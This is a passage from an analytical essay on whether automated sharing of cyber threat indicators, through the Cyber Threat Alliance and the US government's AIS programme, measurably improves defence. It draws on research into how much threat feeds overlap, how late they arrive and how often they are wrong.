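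Human review is most justified where a mistake is hard to undo. If a firewall blocks a harmless domain, someone can unblock it in a minute, but software that wrongly isolates the server holding a hospital's medication records may harm patients before anyone notices. An urgent PHP update falls between these cases because an operator can usually restore the old version, but doing so reopens the flaw.

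## Does automated sharing measurably improve defence?

Researchers have tested several steps of Daniel's argument, mostly on data from outside CTA. Their measurements support his claim that each company sees only part of the threat activity. The evidence that shared indicators arrive in time is weaker, and no published study appears to have counted the attacks that sharing stopped.

### How little the feeds overlap

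*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Some feeds were public, some were commercial, and some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organisations share data. The researchers sorted the address feeds into six types of threat. The share of addresses that appeared in only one feed of a given type was 73 percent for computers that scan the internet for weak points, 88 percent for computers that guess passwords, and more than 97 percent for each of the other four types, which included malware servers and hijacked computers. The file-hash feeds also overlapped very little.

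Expensive feeds also overlap little. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading vendors in a market where a year's subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the vendors' indicators overlapped on average by 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file hashes. The comparison covered only indicators attached to the vendors' reports on a few subject areas. But the researchers treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, which if anything exaggerates the overlap.

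CTA members' data probably overlaps more than the data in these studies. Palo Alto Networks reported early on that many members found 40 to 50 percent of the shared data new, which implies that they already had the rest. Members may mostly catch common malware that reaches everybody's customers. If so, the studies overstate what members learn from each other.

Low overlap is also ambiguous. An indicator that only one vendor lists may be a real discovery that helps everyone when shared, or it may be a mistake that the other vendors avoided. If each vendor sees only a small fraction of threat activity, their combined data may also cover little of it.

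Bouwman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much two vendors would cover by pooling their indicators. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3 percent of the second's. If each had drawn its indicators at random from everything malicious on the internet, the first would know about 1.3 percent of it, the second 13 percent, and the two together 14 percent. Pooling would give the smaller vendor eleven times as many indicators but barely help the larger one, and both would still miss 86 percent. Their real coverage is probably better, because vendors with different customers look in different places and so overlap less than random draws would.

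Li and colleagues checked for gaps directly with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. A computer that contacts many of these addresses is almost certainly scanning. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning computers, and all the scan feeds together listed 1.7 percent of them. The telescope had seen 85 percent of the addresses that the feeds did list, so these feeds were much more incomplete than wrong. Scanning is a mild threat, though, and a vendor can reasonably ignore most of it. The same test can't be run on password-stealing programs, because they don't contact millions of unrelated addresses.

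### How late indicators arrive and how long they last

Li and colleagues also used the telescope to time the feeds. Most scan feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first saw it, and the slowest took almost nine days. For file hashes, the researchers measured the delay from when someone first uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners. Three feeds had a median delay of zero days. In another, a quarter of the hashes arrived at least 1,680 days (more than four and a half years) late.

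The two expensive vendors were also slow. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, although Bouwman and colleagues had only 44 shared indicators to measure. CTA exists to remove this kind of delay. If the hospital's vendor would have taken a month to find the false invoice's domain by itself, an automated feed gives the vendor's customers almost a month of extra protection.

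But automation speeds up only what happens after somebody has spotted the attack. In Daniel's best case, 54 minutes passed between one member detecting an attack and another having protection in place. Suppose the bank's vendor needs two days to recognise the invoice as malicious. With automated sharing, the hospital is protected after two days and 54 minutes. If an analyst instead emails the finding a day later, the hospital is protected after three days. Automation cuts the total by about a third, and nearly all the remaining delay is the time the first vendor took to recognise the invoice.

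How long an indicator stays useful depends heavily on its type. In three feeds of malware servers, more than 40 percent of the 2018 data had also been in the same feeds in 2016. All but one of the botnet feeds, which list hijacked computers, had nothing in common with their 2016 versions. These figures partly reflect how feeds are maintained, since an old entry may just not have been deleted. One malware feed kept almost every address for the whole study, while another removed most of its addresses within six days. Even so, Daniel's rule that technical data has to be used immediately looks too broad, because it fits a hijacked home computer better than a server that criminals may keep for years.

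### The missing count of blocked attacks

A volunteer project during the pandemic provides some of the best evidence on what sharing adds. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose more than 4,000 members produced a blocklist of malicious domains. Much of the list came from existing sources, and established abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4 percent of the domains when the coalition listed them. They had detected only 25.1 percent of the domains related to COVID-19, so the volunteers were good at finding new threats on that subject.

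*Helping hands* reports that automated checks kept the blocklist's false positives low but also caused it to drift towards ordinary phishing. Domains related to COVID-19 made up only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list, and those that were also new made up roughly 1 to 2.7 percent. These figures don't show whether anyone would have visited the domains, or whether the blocklist stopped anyone from doing so.

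CTA and Daniel have given numbers for members, indicators, reports shared early and the fastest time to protection, but apparently never for attacks blocked because of shared data. The closest example is a single case from Palo Alto Networks, in which 29 organisations were protected. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), who collected about six million pieces of STIX data from public sources, note that few studies examine how well such data mitigates attacks. Li and colleagues thought the most useful measure would be a feed's effect on a company's exposure to risk, but outsiders cannot see that.

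CTA's members can measure whether sharing improves their defences. When a member blocks a file because of a shared hash, it could run its own detection tools on the file in the background and record when they would have caught it without the hash. Sharing protected the customers who encountered the file before then. Buyers have not pushed vendors to produce such numbers. The 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2019 judged paid intelligence mostly by informal impressions, and seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting more threats.

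### The government's version

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS), which Daniel and Kenway criticised for attracting so few businesses, does have an outside auditor. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviews it every two years. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these totals:

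| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 came after one federal partner, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 also depended largely on one participant, a security platform that joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the items in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals also add the two collections together, so they probably count many indicators twice.

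AIS had quality problems even when its volume was high. An earlier review, covering 2019 and AIS's record year, 2020, found that the shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. MeriTalk reported that the indicators needed more context. At the rate Daniel gave Kiteworks, CTA's platform handles about as many indicators in a month as AIS did in all of 2024. But AIS's users complained about what they received even in its record year, which is a good reason not to treat CTA's large volumes as evidence of success.

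The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs AIS, has since added a score for its opinion of each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones. Participants told the agency that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding those relevant to their sector. The inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback. Only ten responded, and they called AIS useful.

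AIS's future is uncertain. It costs about $1 million a month to run, and in September 2025 CISA had no final plan for it if the information-sharing law expired. The agency said it did not intend to close AIS soon and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency announced a yearlong review of its own capabilities as it rebuilds after staff cuts.

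CTA's rules differ from AIS's in ways that could explain better results. AIS participants may take data without giving any, while CTA members must contribute, so each new member adds to the pool. AIS hides contributors' identities, so recipients cannot learn whom to distrust, and the agency's opinion score only partly makes up for this. CTA's scoring has also rewarded context, which AIS's users lacked.

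But the participants also differ. CTA's members are security vendors with the software and staff to handle indicators. AIS also serves government agencies and ordinary companies, and officials told the inspector general that some federal bodies lack the resources for machine-readable sharing. A quota might have driven those bodies away. CTA's results may depend more on which members it admits than on how it scores them. Without a comparable public audit of CTA, outsiders cannot be sure that its data is better.

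### A thousand mistakes

Automation can spread errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that CTA's members exchange a million indicators and 0.1 percent are wrong, which means 1,000 harmless addresses or files are flagged as threats. Every member that acts without checking blocks all 1,000 for its customers. Each mistake could therefore affect the customers of all 39 members instead of just one. At the volume Daniel described, a million indicators pass through the platform in about three days.

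Real error rates can be this high or higher. In the largest file-hash feed that Li and colleagues studied, about 0.1 percent of 944,257 hashes belonged to known software. The known software listed across the feeds included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. About 1.6 percent of the addresses newly added to one paid list of malware servers belonged to content delivery networks. These networks serve many websites from the same addresses, so blocking one address also cuts off harmless sites. Other feeds listed addresses used by GitHub and Bing. Even a few mistakes like these do a lot of harm, because far more customers use Office than will ever encounter a particular malicious file.

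The easiest safeguard is to compare each indicator automatically with a list of popular websites and known software. This takes a fraction of a second and would keep the calculator from being wrongly flagged, but it wouldn't protect the website of a small accounting firm.

Waiting for a second vendor to confirm the indicator has much bigger drawbacks. More than 97 percent of the malware-server addresses in Li and colleagues' study appeared in only one feed, so a vendor that insisted on confirmation would discard nearly all of them. For the few indicators that both expensive vendors listed, it would have waited over a month on average. The second vendor might also have copied the entry from the first, which would make the confirmation worthless.

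Human review is even slower. If an analyst spent one minute on each indicator, reviewing a million would take almost 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

A vendor could compromise by having its products record matches for an hour before they block anything. If an indicator matches a file at thousands of customers at once, the file is probably legitimate, and an analyst can review that one indicator rather than the whole million. But an outbreak like WannaCry might look much the same for that hour, and the wait would more than double Daniel's best time of 54 minutes. The delay makes sense for indicators that could disrupt many customers, but a vendor can safely block an unknown domain immediately if it was registered yesterday.

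### If attackers change the indicators first

If AI lets criminals rewrite the false invoice for every victim, sharing the hash of one version won't help detect the others, however quickly it is shared. Business groups, however, told Congress that AI threats make renewing the information-sharing law urgent, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

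Defenders can reply that attackers find it harder to change their methods. The Pyramid of Pain, a model used by security analysts, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace, with file hashes at the bottom and techniques at the top. However often criminals rewrite the invoice program, it still has to read the passwords stored on the clerk's computer and send them somewhere. A security product that flags any unfamiliar program reading those passwords can catch versions nobody has seen before. It will also flag some legitimate programs, such as a new password manager, so a rule like this needs more careful testing than a hash does.

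Detection by one vendor probably hurts attackers less than vendors sometimes claim. Bouwman and colleagues quote a director at CrowdStrike as saying that if attackers are detected on one machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped". Their own measurements make this doubtful. When two leading vendors have less than 3 percent of a group's known addresses in common, a group detected by one can keep using most of its servers against the other's customers. If vendors shared what they detect, the group would have to replace more of its servers.

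Techniques, which sit higher on the pyramid, are hard to put into a form that computers can act on. *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a 2020 blog post, argues that this is why most sharing takes place at the bottom. CTA's platform fits that description, since in 2022 it carried mainly raw data and analysts wrote the playbooks. The reply therefore supports sharing more than it supports machine speed, because an analyst can take a day to properly explain a technique that attackers will use for years.

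Automated sharing helps most with indicators between these extremes, such as the domain that collects the bank clerk's password. Criminals have to register and set up a domain, so they have a reason to use it on more than one victim. If the hospital's vendor learns of the domain within the hour, it can still block the theft, even if the invoice that reaches the hospital has a hash nobody has seen before.
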